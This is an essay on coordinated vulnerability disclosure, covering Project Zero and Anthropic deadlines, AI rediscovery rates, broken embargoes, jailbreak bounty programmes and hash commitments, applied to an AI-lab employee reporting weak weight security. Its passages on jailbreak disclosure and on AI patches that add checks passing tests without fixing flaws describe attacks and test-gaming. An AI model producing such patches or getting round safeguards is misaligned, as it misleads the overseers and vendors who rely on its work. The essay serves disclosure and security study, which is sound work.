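The 90-day limit soon caused a public quarrel. Microsoft said it would have a patch for one flaw shortly after the deadline, but Google reportedly refused to wait two more days, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*. In February 2015 Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors that promised a patch within that time. Google (2015) also said that Chrome and Android were subject to the same deadlines, and urged other researchers to adopt deadlines of their own.

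Project Zero had usually published the details of a flaw as soon as it was fixed, if the vendor met the deadline. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days in every case. Tim Willis, a member of the team, explained that if vendors patched early, users would have more time to install the patch before the details came out. He also hoped vendors would use the full period to look for the underlying cause, which too many patches left unfixed. A year later, Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how fast vendors produced patches. Vendors still worried that details would come out before most users had installed the patch. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days to write a patch and, if they met that deadline, gave users 30 more days to install it.

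| Policy from | If the vendor repairs the flaw in time | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Details usually published once the flaw is fixed | Published on day 90 |
| February 2015 | The same | Day 90, with up to 14 days' grace |
| January 2020 | Day 90 | Day 90, with up to 14 days' grace |
| 2021 | 30 days after the repair | Day 90, with up to 14 days' grace |
| 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
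| 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

Willis had expected to shorten the 2021 limits gradually, beginning with 84 and 28 days in 2022, both multiples of seven so that fewer deadlines would fall on a weekend. But the limits did not change for five years. The main policy change in that period came when Willis (2025) addressed delays in passing fixes to the makers of products that contain the flawed software. Within a week of reporting a flaw, the team began announcing that it had done so.

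By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws to vendors with a 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 95.5% of them in time, and Project Zero published the other 95 before users had a patch. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Google's researchers had also reported flaws without deadlines, so the contrast with their earlier experience is some evidence that deadlines help. But nobody can say how much vendors would have improved without them. Some vendors also put Project Zero's reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from slower fixes for flaws that other people reported.

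Since February 2015, vendors appear to have worked towards the deadline. They fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days. Of the 298 still open, they fixed 238, or four-fifths, during the grace period. The threat of disclosure was also believable, because Google had extended its deadlines in only ten cases. Four of those involved flaws already under attack, for which the limit was seven days.

Project Zero denies that publishing a few unrepaired flaws helps attackers much. A modern attack usually needs several flaws, and Project Zero typically publishes only one of them. In its view, anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably find a substitute for that one too. A patch also tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. These arguments are reasonable for browsers and phones, but they don't apply well to the theft of a lab's model weights, because a thief may have no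 easy substitute for an insider's account of the lab's defences.

### The shorter deadlines of 2026

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The new policy removes the grace period, which held back details for 30 days after a fix. A vendor that finishes a fix on day 10 gets more time under the 90-day limit than under the old policy, which would have released the details on day 40. A vendor that finishes on day 85 now gets five days before publication instead of 30.

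Silvanovich gave three reasons, all related to AI. First, attackers can find and exploit flaws faster, and more than one party is likely to find the same flaw. Second, attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret for another 30 days gives users a false sense of security. In 2001, Marc Maiffret had described attackers studying patches, but the work then took skill and time. The third reason is the volume of reports. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. It will still tell a vendor if a repair doesn't work, but its opinion of the repair will no longer affect the date.

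Before deciding, the team consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. They objected mainly that an immediate cut to the deadline would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that engineers would fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more serious ones from other finders. Some vendors might also decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that delay still has some short-term benefit, and the team chose a schedule it considered difficult but realistic.

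The worked example supports the vendors on the last point. A deadline earlier than any date the vendor would choose to meet adds days of exposure without speeding up the repair. Lowering the limit in stages makes sense if vendors use the time to make repairs easier, for instance by automating their tests. If they don't, the 30-day limit will mostly result in more flaws becoming public before they are repaired.

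Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic made a larger cut to its own deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the deadline falls from 90 days to 30 if the severity is high or critical, and to 45 otherwise. If a vendor doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days before sharing the full technical details, down from 45. It makes exceptions for repairs that are unavoidably slow.

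Anthropic argued that older policies assumed people would write repairs at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. It said these assumptions no longer hold because AI models can now help with repairs, and because it was seeing the same flaw found independently more often as the models improved. It also promised to include guidance with each report, and a patch or other remedy where possible. This help matters most to small open-source projects, which can't assign more engineers when a deadline gets shorter.

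Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argued that all flaws should have the same deadline because severity does not change how likely attackers are to find them. That is true of the likelihood, but the expected harm also depends on what attackers can do with the flaw. Anthropic's two deadlines take account of this. Project Zero can use a single deadline partly because it reports only flaws of substantial severity.

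Anthropic also admitted that it had not enforced its old 90-day limit. Some serious flaws had passed the deadline without publication, and it was giving the maintainers another 30 days. It may have had good reasons to be patient with volunteers, but vendors who see deadlines pass without consequence will take the next one less seriously. Similarly, if an employee at an AI lab sets a date for escalating a warning and then lets it pass, managers may reasonably assume that the next date is negotiable too.

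Anthropic kept its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using, and Project Zero still follows Google's separate policy for such flaws, which has also set a seven-day limit. Once people are under attack, secrecy protects them much less and a warning can help them more. A lab could set a similarly short limit for internal warnings that come with signs of an attack in progress, such as unexplained copying of large files. After seven days, though, it would be sensible to inform somebody who could intervene, rather than the public.

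### How often AI finds the same flaw twice

Both organisations justify shorter deadlines partly by saying that someone else is now more likely to find the same vulnerability independently, but neither announcement says how often this happens. Two sets of figures from autumn 2026 allow a rough check of the claim.

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Echo had three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, search the same versions of three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential flaws remained. One appeared on all three models' lists, 20 each appeared on two, and 100 each appeared on only one.

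An embargo fails if even one attacker finds the flaw, so the risk depends on how many people are searching as well as on how much any two models' lists overlap. Echo's counts imply that a flaw on one model's list had about a 16% chance of being on any other model's list. If ten searchers each had an independent 16% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. The true figure is probably lower because searches are not independent, since many searchers find the easy flaws and few find the hard ones, but it could still be high.

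*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google uses to find flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli generates many test programs to see which ones make V8 fail, while BigSleep uses a language model. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Groß warned that this kind of comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, which was roughly 60% in separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023.

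These rates are higher than the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found in 2017, but the studies measured different things. Neither new study tracks rediscovery over time, so they can't confirm that it is rising. Anthropic and Project Zero could probably settle that question by publishing how often someone else reported a flaw they had already found while it was under embargo. Their claim that rediscovery is rising is plausible, especially for popular software that many people now examine with similar models.

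Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that in July 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted attacks on only 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that, for now, AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The real share may be higher because defenders don't notice every attack, but the figure suggests that most of these flaws were not under attack while vendors worked on them.

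Anthropic's other assumption, that repairs can now move faster, may be too optimistic for difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate, often closing only some of the routes or adding checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. The six flaws were unusually hard and the labs have since released newer models, so these results don't describe ordinary repairs today. But they show how a vendor in a hurry could meet a 30-day deadline with a patch that doesn't work, and Project Zero's dates no longer depend on whether the patch works.

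The new rediscovery figures, like the older ones, are more relevant to ways around a model's safeguards than to a lab's internal access rules. But a lab with poor access rules can often reduce the danger before fully fixing them, for example by removing most people's access to the weights within a day.

An escalation deadline could be short even where rediscovery is unlikely. The vendors' main objection to Project Zero's plan was that a missed deadline would help attackers, and that objection largely disappears if the warning goes in confidence to one additional trusted person. Their worry about priorities still applies, because an employee sees only part of a lab's security, and a fixed date could pull engineers away from a worse weakness that somebody else had reported without a deadline. The lab could address this by showing the next recipient what it had prioritized and why.

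## Who is told: coordinators, regulators and outside evaluators

An employee who sets an escalation deadline has to decide who to warn if the lab misses it. People who find software flaws can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC can't order anyone to fix a flaw, but Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched the flaws it handled sooner than other flaws.

### What a coordinator adds

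CERT/CC's *What is Coordination?* advises finders to try the vendor first. It says they can ask for help if the vendor hasn't replied after about two weeks, or if the flaw could cause damage nationwide.

CERT/CC checks each report before taking the case, and turns down some valid ones because the flaw is minor or CERT/CC's staff are too busy. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and starts its usual 45-day countdown to publication. It may help test the patch, and sends the vendor and the finder a draft of its public notice a week or two before publication. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn companies that build the flawed software into their own products, and publishes anyway.

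A vendor can dismiss a stranger's claim more easily than the same claim from a neutral body that has checked it. Vendors and finders argue over whether a flaw is reproducible, whether it affects security and how much detail to publish. CERT/CC finds that an experienced outsider can often calm these disputes. A second opinion of this kind could have helped Andrew Harris at Microsoft.

The centre also protects finders. CERT/CC normally gives the vendor the finder's name but withholds it on request. If a vendor has a history of threatening people, a coordinator can act as what CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* calls an "anonymizing proxy". Finders can stay anonymous even to the centre by using a pseudonym and a throwaway email account.

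A coordinator like CERT/CC would help a lab employee less than it helps an outside finder. If only six people know that nobody reviews the access logs, the lab can narrow an anonymous report to those six. CERT/CC leaves finders free to publish whenever they like, but an employee may have signed an agreement not to. CERT/CC puts pressure on unresponsive vendors mainly through the threat of publication, so a coordinator for insiders would need some other way to put pressure on the lab.

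Before publication, CERT/CC may share the details with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including vendors whose products do not have the flaw, outside experts and its own sponsors. Sharing details this widely makes sense when many companies have to write or install a patch. The people an AI lab insider tells can add pressure or a second opinion, but they can't fix the lab's servers, and they can leak the details just as easily as a software vendor could.

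### Three broken embargoes

CERT/CC warns that an embargo becomes much more likely to fail as more parties join it. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the details before the fix is ready. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten recipients, 40% for fifty and 63% for a hundred. In reality, some recipients are much riskier than others, and details can escape without any recipient passing them on. Three well-known embargo failures had quite different causes.

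In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. An attacker could plant false addresses in a DNS server and redirect everyone who relied on it. *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) reports that the attack took less than ten seconds in Kaminsky's tests. Vendors released patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public before his talk at the Black Hat conference on 6 August.

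On 21 July a researcher known as Halvar Flake published a guess anyway. It was close but incomplete, according to natron's post to the Full Disclosure list that day, *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (2008). Matasano, a security company that Kaminsky had briefed, then posted the missing details. It quickly removed the post, but natron's feed reader had already saved a copy. According to CircleID's timeline (2008), attack code was public on 23 July and reports of possible attacks followed on 28 July.

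Thomas Ptacek of Matasano apologised. According to Linux Journal's *Details of DNS Glitch Slip into the Wild*, he said the company had written the post in advance, to use once somebody else disclosed the flaw, and had published it by accident. Ptacek had been one of the sceptics who doubted that Kaminsky had found anything new. He had no DNS software to repair, but Kaminsky told him the details to help get the patch widely installed, as Ptacek recalled in *Major DNS flaw revealed* (Nichols, 2008). An insider who briefs a respected expert so that the expert can vouch for a warning also risks an accidental leak.

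Flake did not apologise. He argued that the secrecy gave nobody extra time, because it depended on criminals not finding the flaw before August. His own guess supports this, since he got nearly the right answer from only the patch and a few hints. But Kaminsky had still gained 13 days to warn organisations, which he called "more than I probably deserved" in iTnews' *DNS flaw details heighten urgency to patch*. The embargo seems to have been useful even though it failed.

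Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws in the design of computer processors, let a program read memory that belonged to other programs, including passwords. Researchers reported them in June 2017. Intel and the other companies involved told few people and planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but the news broke on 3 January because outsiders could see the repairs. Developers had been adding the repairs to Linux, whose code is public, and an observer noticed that one change looked like a security patch prepared under a deadline (Willison, 2018).

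Art Manion of CERT/CC told the US Senate in July 2018 that the companies had not involved CERT/CC before the Meltdown and Spectre flaws became public, and that telling so few people had left many organisations unprepared (Manion 2018, *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*). Some rushed updates did harm, including one for older versions of Windows that accidentally let any user take complete control of the computer. ITPro's *Intel didn't warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reported that Intel had not told the US government's own computer emergency team either. According to MeriTalk, Senator John Thune complained that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, by contrast, had been told early.

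Manion would have told more people. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, and of none caused by the US government's coordination centres. He was defending his own organisation's practice, and a leak to a spy might never be discovered, but the record is some evidence that a careful coordinator can keep secrets. He also pointed out that telling governments late may achieve nothing. A Microsoft programme gives some governments five days' notice, which would have been too late here because the embargo broke six days early.

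A lab's repairs to its own servers would not be public in this way. But its staff will notice if hundreds of them lose access to the weights on the same morning, so the lab should assume the secret will spread internally once the repair begins.

The most recent of the three cases concerns SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft gives selected security companies early notice of flaws so they can prepare defences for their customers. Members of this programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and normally get 24 hours' notice of a patch, or five days' if they have passed closer screening, according to The Mainstream (2025). Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said Microsoft told members about the SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025, as InnovationAus' *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* reports. Microsoft first saw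 attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July and released its patch the next day.

Childs thought the most likely explanation was that a member had used the notice to build an exploit. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that Microsoft, which blamed Chinese state-backed hackers, had begun to investigate a possible leak. The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one, because the attackers could have found the flaws themselves. However, Microsoft had accused another Chinese member of breaking the programme's rules more than a decade earlier.

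At least a dozen members were Chinese organisations, and Chinese security companies face legal pressure to pass early information about flaws to their government, according to The Wire China (2025). A non-disclosure agreement offers little protection against that pressure. In August Microsoft reportedly stopped giving demonstration exploits to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, and sent them only general descriptions (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). An insider should likewise ask who could compel a recipient to hand over the warning, and give less detail to recipients who don't need it.

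### Are embargoes still worth keeping?

Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack. In April 2026 he asked on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, whether embargoes had become pointless. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he wrote that people using large language models (LLMs) were sending his projects a flood of reports. He was tempted to assume that anyone else with the same tools could find the same flaws.

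Several maintainers agreed. Willy Tarreau had already stopped relying on embargoes. He released fixes immediately and left unnecessary details out of the public description, because he thought secrecy now mainly prolonged users' exposure (Tarreau, 2026, in the same thread). According to Lang (2026), independent groups were reporting the same flaw to Red Hat while it was still under embargo. A few weeks later, Coopersmith (2026) noted that some Linux kernel and DNS server developers seemed to be moving in the same direction.

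Dahlman (2026) objected that the cost of a discovery matters. A flaw found with a small model on a desktop computer is effectively public, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find may not be. He added that ending the embargo would not speed up the repair and would interrupt the people working on it.

In his follow-up, Stanley gave two more reasons for openness. His team was handling so many secret reports that it was accidentally breaking more embargoes, and publishing reports immediately would let more volunteers help. He settled on keeping flaws secret only when necessary. But openness can discourage people from reporting flaws. A contributor posting as ROI AI (2026), who had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack, was dismayed that it had made a serious one public and would not have reported that flaw if they had known this would happen.

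Tarreau's argument and the figures on rediscovery barely apply to a lab's access rules, because outsiders can't run those rules through an LLM. ROI AI's complaint applies more strongly to lab employees, who could lose their jobs as well as their trust in the process. Stanley also worried that when developers used public LLMs to work on secret flaws, the operators might train on what they typed. Insiders have a more immediate reason to be careful, because drafting a warning with the lab's own chatbot could reveal it to the lab.

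OpenAI responded to the same problem by planning the embargo more carefully. In October 2026 it proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws, following its work on the programming language PHP, in which the security company Wiz had independently found a flaw that another team found with an OpenAI model. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), those repairing the flaw would first confirm it and test a fix, then bring in affected organisations, governments and a wider group of operators, and publish guidance once the patch was out. They would choose early recipients based on each recipient's role in protecting others, the time it needs and its ability to handle sensitive information, and would give each one only the details needed for its task. Those criteria also suit an insider's warning, if "protecting others" includes being able to make the lab act.

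### Schemes for reporting flaws in AI

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) is one of several proposals to adapt CVD to AI. It extends disclosure from vulnerabilities to flaws. The developer would publish the model's purpose and limits, and unexpected behaviour outside them would count as a flaw. Someone who found a flaw would report it to the developer, software would help reproduce it, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Confirmed flaws would go into a public catalogue like the one for software vulnerabilities.

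The panel matters because people expect AI models to make mistakes. One unwanted email that gets past a spam filter proves very little, but an easy, repeatable way past it is worth reporting. Without a panel, a developer could reject a valid report by claiming that the failure was within the system's normal error rate. An insider would benefit from outside judges, but a panel that judges model behaviour would have no reason to consider an unreviewed access log. The method would work better for broken safety commitments, because the lab has already published the standard that the judges would apply.

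*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a coordinator inside the US government to receive early warnings of models that could, for example, help novices make biological weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks. Some finders would be required by law to report such abilities, and others would do so voluntarily. Before the information became public, the coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", meaning agencies, AI companies and others who could prepare.

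This process comes closer to what an insider needs, since it does not rely on a threat to publish and would make specific agencies responsible for acting. But it covers what a model can do, so a lab could report every dangerous ability promptly and still leave the weights badly guarded. Warnings about containment fit best, because the definition includes a model's ability to evade human control through deception.

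*FLARE-AI* is a working tool that its developers released in July 2026 after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. A reporter fills in one form and can send the completed report to several developers, coordinators and public databases, or download it without sending it to anyone. *FLARE-AI* also includes a survey of 12 existing reporting systems. Nine allowed public disclosure, but only three allowed anonymous reports. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields.

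The tool accepts anonymous reports about nearly any safety or security problem, so a determined employee could probably use it. But its designers had outside researchers and users in mind, and a form with a field for the version of the model that misbehaved is awkward for reporting that a security team lacks authority. One recipient is CERT/CC, which forwards reports to the vendor as soon as practical and normally publishes them later. CERT/CC can delay or decline publication, but an employee reporting a way to gain unauthorized access to a model's weights should reach an agreement with it about publication before sending the details.

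Some labs also run their own programmes for jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic for jailbreaks that draw out help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's terms cover all findings and communications. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automatic reply.

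Unlike an ordinary embargo, these terms have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that a researcher may be unable to warn a second lab whose model has the same weakness, and that each lab rates the severity of its own failures. They accept that full prompts and harmful outputs should stay secret. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and tell governments and other affected labs. Both have a stake, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But the contract terms they quote support their main complaint.

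Anthropic has accepted looser terms in its newer channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use the channel without signing a secrecy agreement. Researchers can warn other labs, and they can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser terms to outside pressure. The US government had cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model days after its launch, reportedly over a jailbreak of this kind.

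Labs can also warn one another. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot in which developers privately share significant risks and remedies. This could spread news of a containment failure quickly, but each lab's management decides what to share, so the arrangement doesn't help an employee whose management has ignored the problem.

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | What may be published | Use to a lab's own staff |
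|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | Users and outside researchers | The developer, with a panel for disputes | Confirmed flaws | Little, unless the model itself misbehaves |
| Disclosure of dual-use capabilities | Finders, some under a legal duty | A government coordinator, then defenders | Details, after defenders have had time to prepare | Some, for dangerous abilities and containment |
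| *FLARE-AI* | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Developers, coordinators and databases of the reporter's choice | Depends on each recipient's rules | Possible, but the form suits faults in a particular model |
| Weapons-related jailbreak bounties | Outsiders whom the lab accepts | The lab | Nothing without the lab's consent | None for weak security or monitoring |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | Anyone | Anthropic, and other affected labs | Findings, once the timing is coordinated | None for weak security or monitoring |
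| Sharing between labs | Developers | Other developers | No fixed rule | None without management's agreement |

None of these schemes properly serves an employee who wants to report poor weight security or missing monitoring. Most start with a problem that an outsider can observe in a model. An employee who used one to report a jailbreak would still be bound by their confidentiality agreement.

### Who could coordinate for an insider?

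A suitable recipient would be independent of the lab, able to keep the details secret, skilled enough to check them and able to make the lab fix the problem. The ratings below are judgements about typical bodies, and a particular committee or agency could be better or worse. They include CERT/CC for comparison.

| Candidate | Independence | Keeping secrets | Technical skill | Power to compel repair |
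|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Low | High | Varies | High, if directors use it |
| Government AI institute | Fairly high | Probably high | High | Low by itself |
| Regulator | High | Moderate | Often low | High where the law provides it |
| Outside evaluator | Moderate | Moderate | High on models, less certain on servers | Low |
| CERT/CC | High | High before publication | High on software | Low without publication |

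Telling a *board committee* lets the fewest new people into the secret, because directors are already entitled to the company's confidential information. The board can also order executives to act, which no outside evaluator can do. But directors are responsible for the company's interests and get most of their information from its managers. OpenAI employees reportedly took security worries to the board before late 2022, and colleagues were still complaining about similar lapses years later. It makes sense to tell a board early, but it would need an independent expert to check what managers tell it.

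*Government AI institutes*, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ specialists who test advanced models. They do not depend on a lab's profits, but they have relied heavily on labs' cooperation for access to models. Manion's evidence about American coordination centres gives some reason to trust government bodies with secrets. An institute that can't order a fix can alert a part of government that can. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a government may act and how drastic the result can be. An employee who wanted only better access controls might see the government take a product off the market.

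Governments also have their own interests. Manion noted that they can be customers as well as regulators, and that vendors need to trust that a government will use early information only for defence. A lab's home government probably wants the lab's weights protected, but a foreign government might prefer to copy them, so an employee at an overseas office should not assume that the nearest institute is the safest one to tell.

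A *regulator* with legal authority can demand documents, set a date and impose a penalty, which is the kind of pressure an escalation deadline needs. The California attorney general's hotline is one of several reporting channels based on statute. But a lawyer in a regulator's office may not be able to tell a serious weakness in the security of model weights from an ordinary dispute between engineers. If the regulator hires experts to find out, more people learn the details, and a formal case may eventually put some of those details in court records.

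*Outside evaluators* such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, could by contrast quickly understand a complaint about poor monitoring, and perhaps test it. But they lack authority. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, labs listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and give no guarantee of acting. Evaluators also depend on labs for access, which a lab can refuse to renew. Contact with evaluators can be risky for staff too. According to the Associated Press, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR.

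Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a body that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Participating labs would fund the rewards, so the body's independence would depend on whether they could withdraw the money after an unwelcome finding. To handle reports from lab employees as well, the body would need both staff who could assess a lab's internal security and the right to inspect it.

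Until such a body exists, two recipients could divide the work. An institute or evaluator could examine the evidence and tell the regulator only that it had confirmed a serious weakness in weight security, how urgent the repair was and what the lab must be able to show afterwards. The regulator could then demand the repair without learning how a thief could exploit the weakness. The evaluator's contract with the lab would have to allow it to speak to the government, which is one of the exceptions that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want in jailbreak agreements. A report of a broken promise needs less caution if it involves no security gap, and an employee could take it straight to the regulator.

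## What can be published before a weakness is fixed

If a lab still delays after an employee has confidentially warned an evaluator and a regulator, the employee may want to make part of the warning public. A public notice can contain anything from a single sentence to a working attack. In its disclosure guidance, Project Zero distinguishes between announcing that a flaw exists, which it thinks rarely helps attackers, and publishing the technical details.

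### Six stages of detail

| What the notice gives | Use to defenders | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | They can prepare for a repair | Almost none, since all complex software has flaws |
| The product | They know whether the flaw concerns them | A smaller area to search |
| The severity | They can decide how urgently to act | A clue to whether the search is worth the effort |
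| How users can protect themselves | Some safety before the repair arrives | A hint at where the flaw is |
| How the flaw works | They can check the repair and look for similar flaws | Most of what a skilled attacker needs |
| A working exploit | They can test their own systems | An attack that novices may be able to run |

Vendors don't always release these in order. Before the curl release of October 2023, the public knew only which product was affected and how severe the flaw was. Advice on protection is often the hardest to publish early because it can reveal where the flaw is. If curl had published its advice on proxy settings before the release, readers would have known to study how curl handles proxies.

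Project Zero publishes demonstration code with its reports, arguing that it helps administrators decide which patches to install first and helps security experts recognise attacks. Critics say criminals can reuse the code. Project Zero accepts that this may happen with a "full chain" exploit, which contains every step of an attack, but says that almost all of its code needs substantial further work before criminals could use it. AI has made that work quicker, as Silvanovich argued, which weakens Project Zero's reply. A full description of a flaw may therefore be nearly as dangerous as an exploit.

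Poor security for model weights is the military case in Swire's model. A public notice about it can leave out the technical details without losing much. The lab's engineers and anyone checking their work can receive those details privately. The public mainly needs to know which lab has the weakness, how serious it is and whether anyone is fixing it.

### Project Zero's early alerts

On 29 July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. For example, one entry lists a flaw reported to AMD in its Radeon graphics products on 9 October 2026, with a deadline of 7 January 2027. The entry doesn't give the flaw's type or severity.

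The trial deals with what Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". When a chip maker fixes a driver, the phone makers that use the driver still have to add the fix to their own software and send it to customers. With an early alert, they know to ask the chip maker about the fix. Project Zero could warn the phone makers privately instead, but it normally refuses requests to do so because it has seen private sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

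Willis admitted that the alerts would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose products nobody else builds on, since only those vendors can make the repair. He accepted this because they were a minority of the vendors receiving reports. A lab that guards its own weights is in the same position, so the official reason for the alerts doesn't apply to it. But an employee whose managers have ignored a warning would publish to draw that unwelcome attention to the lab.

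Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that an alert with no severity rating could cause needless panic. He also objected that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader, Ian McKellar, replied that half of the flaws Google then listed were in its own products. On 3 November 2026, the list showed six flaws that had passed their deadlines without a repair, five of them in Android or Google's Pixel phones.

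Willis called the policy "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers." That is fair for each entry but less so for the whole list, because an attacker can look for patterns in it. Of the 44 unrepaired flaws still within their deadlines that day, 30 were in Apple's software for handling images, which suggests a good place to search. An employee who published a series of vague alerts about one lab could likewise reveal more than intended.

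There is little sign so far that the alerts make vendors fix flaws faster. Google Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025* records repair times for 37 flaws, 13 of which took more than 90 days. That is about 35%, compared with about 15% of the flaws Project Zero reported between February 2015 and July 2025. The sample is small and a few vendors account for most of it, so it doesn't show that the alerts slowed vendors down. The trial was also supposed to show how long repairs take to reach people's devices, but the list marks the date they arrived as unknown for about four-fifths of the reports closed in 2026.

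The trial appears to be continuing. Silvanovich doesn't mention it in the announcement of the new deadlines in November 2026, but Project Zero's website still links to the list. The alerts will give less advance notice as the deadlines shrink. Once the deadline is 30 days, an alert issued a week after the report will come only about three weeks before the full details.

### Sealing a report with a hash

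People believe Project Zero's alerts because of its record. An unknown employee has no such record and can't publish the evidence. A hash commitment partly solves this by letting the employee prove later what they wrote at the time.

Anthropic used the method in April 2026, when it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could describe very few of them in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For some of the unpatched flaws, they published digests of the reports and exploits and promised to release the documents within 135 days of notifying the vendors.

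A digest is a short string of characters that a hash function computes from a file. The hash function Anthropic used, SHA-3-224, always gives 56 characters, however long the file is. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct a file from its digest or find two different files with the same digest.

An employee could use a hash commitment as follows:

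1. Write the report, *m*, and generate a long random number, *r*.
2. Join the two and compute the digest, *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
3. Publish *c*, and keep *r* and *m* secret.
4. Later, reveal *r* and *m*. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that the result is *c*.

The random number matters because an attacker who can't reverse a digest may still be able to guess the text. Suppose the sealed report contained only a lab's name and a sentence such as "Nobody reviews access to the weights". An attacker could list 50 likely weaknesses at ten labs, each in 200 wordings, and an ordinary computer could compute the digests of all 100,000 sentences in about a second. If one matched the report's digest, the attacker would know the secret. With a random number of 256 bits, the attacker would also have to guess which of about 10⁷⁷ numbers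 the employee had used. A long report with unpredictable detail is hard to guess anyway, but a short one, or one written on a standard form, needs the random number.

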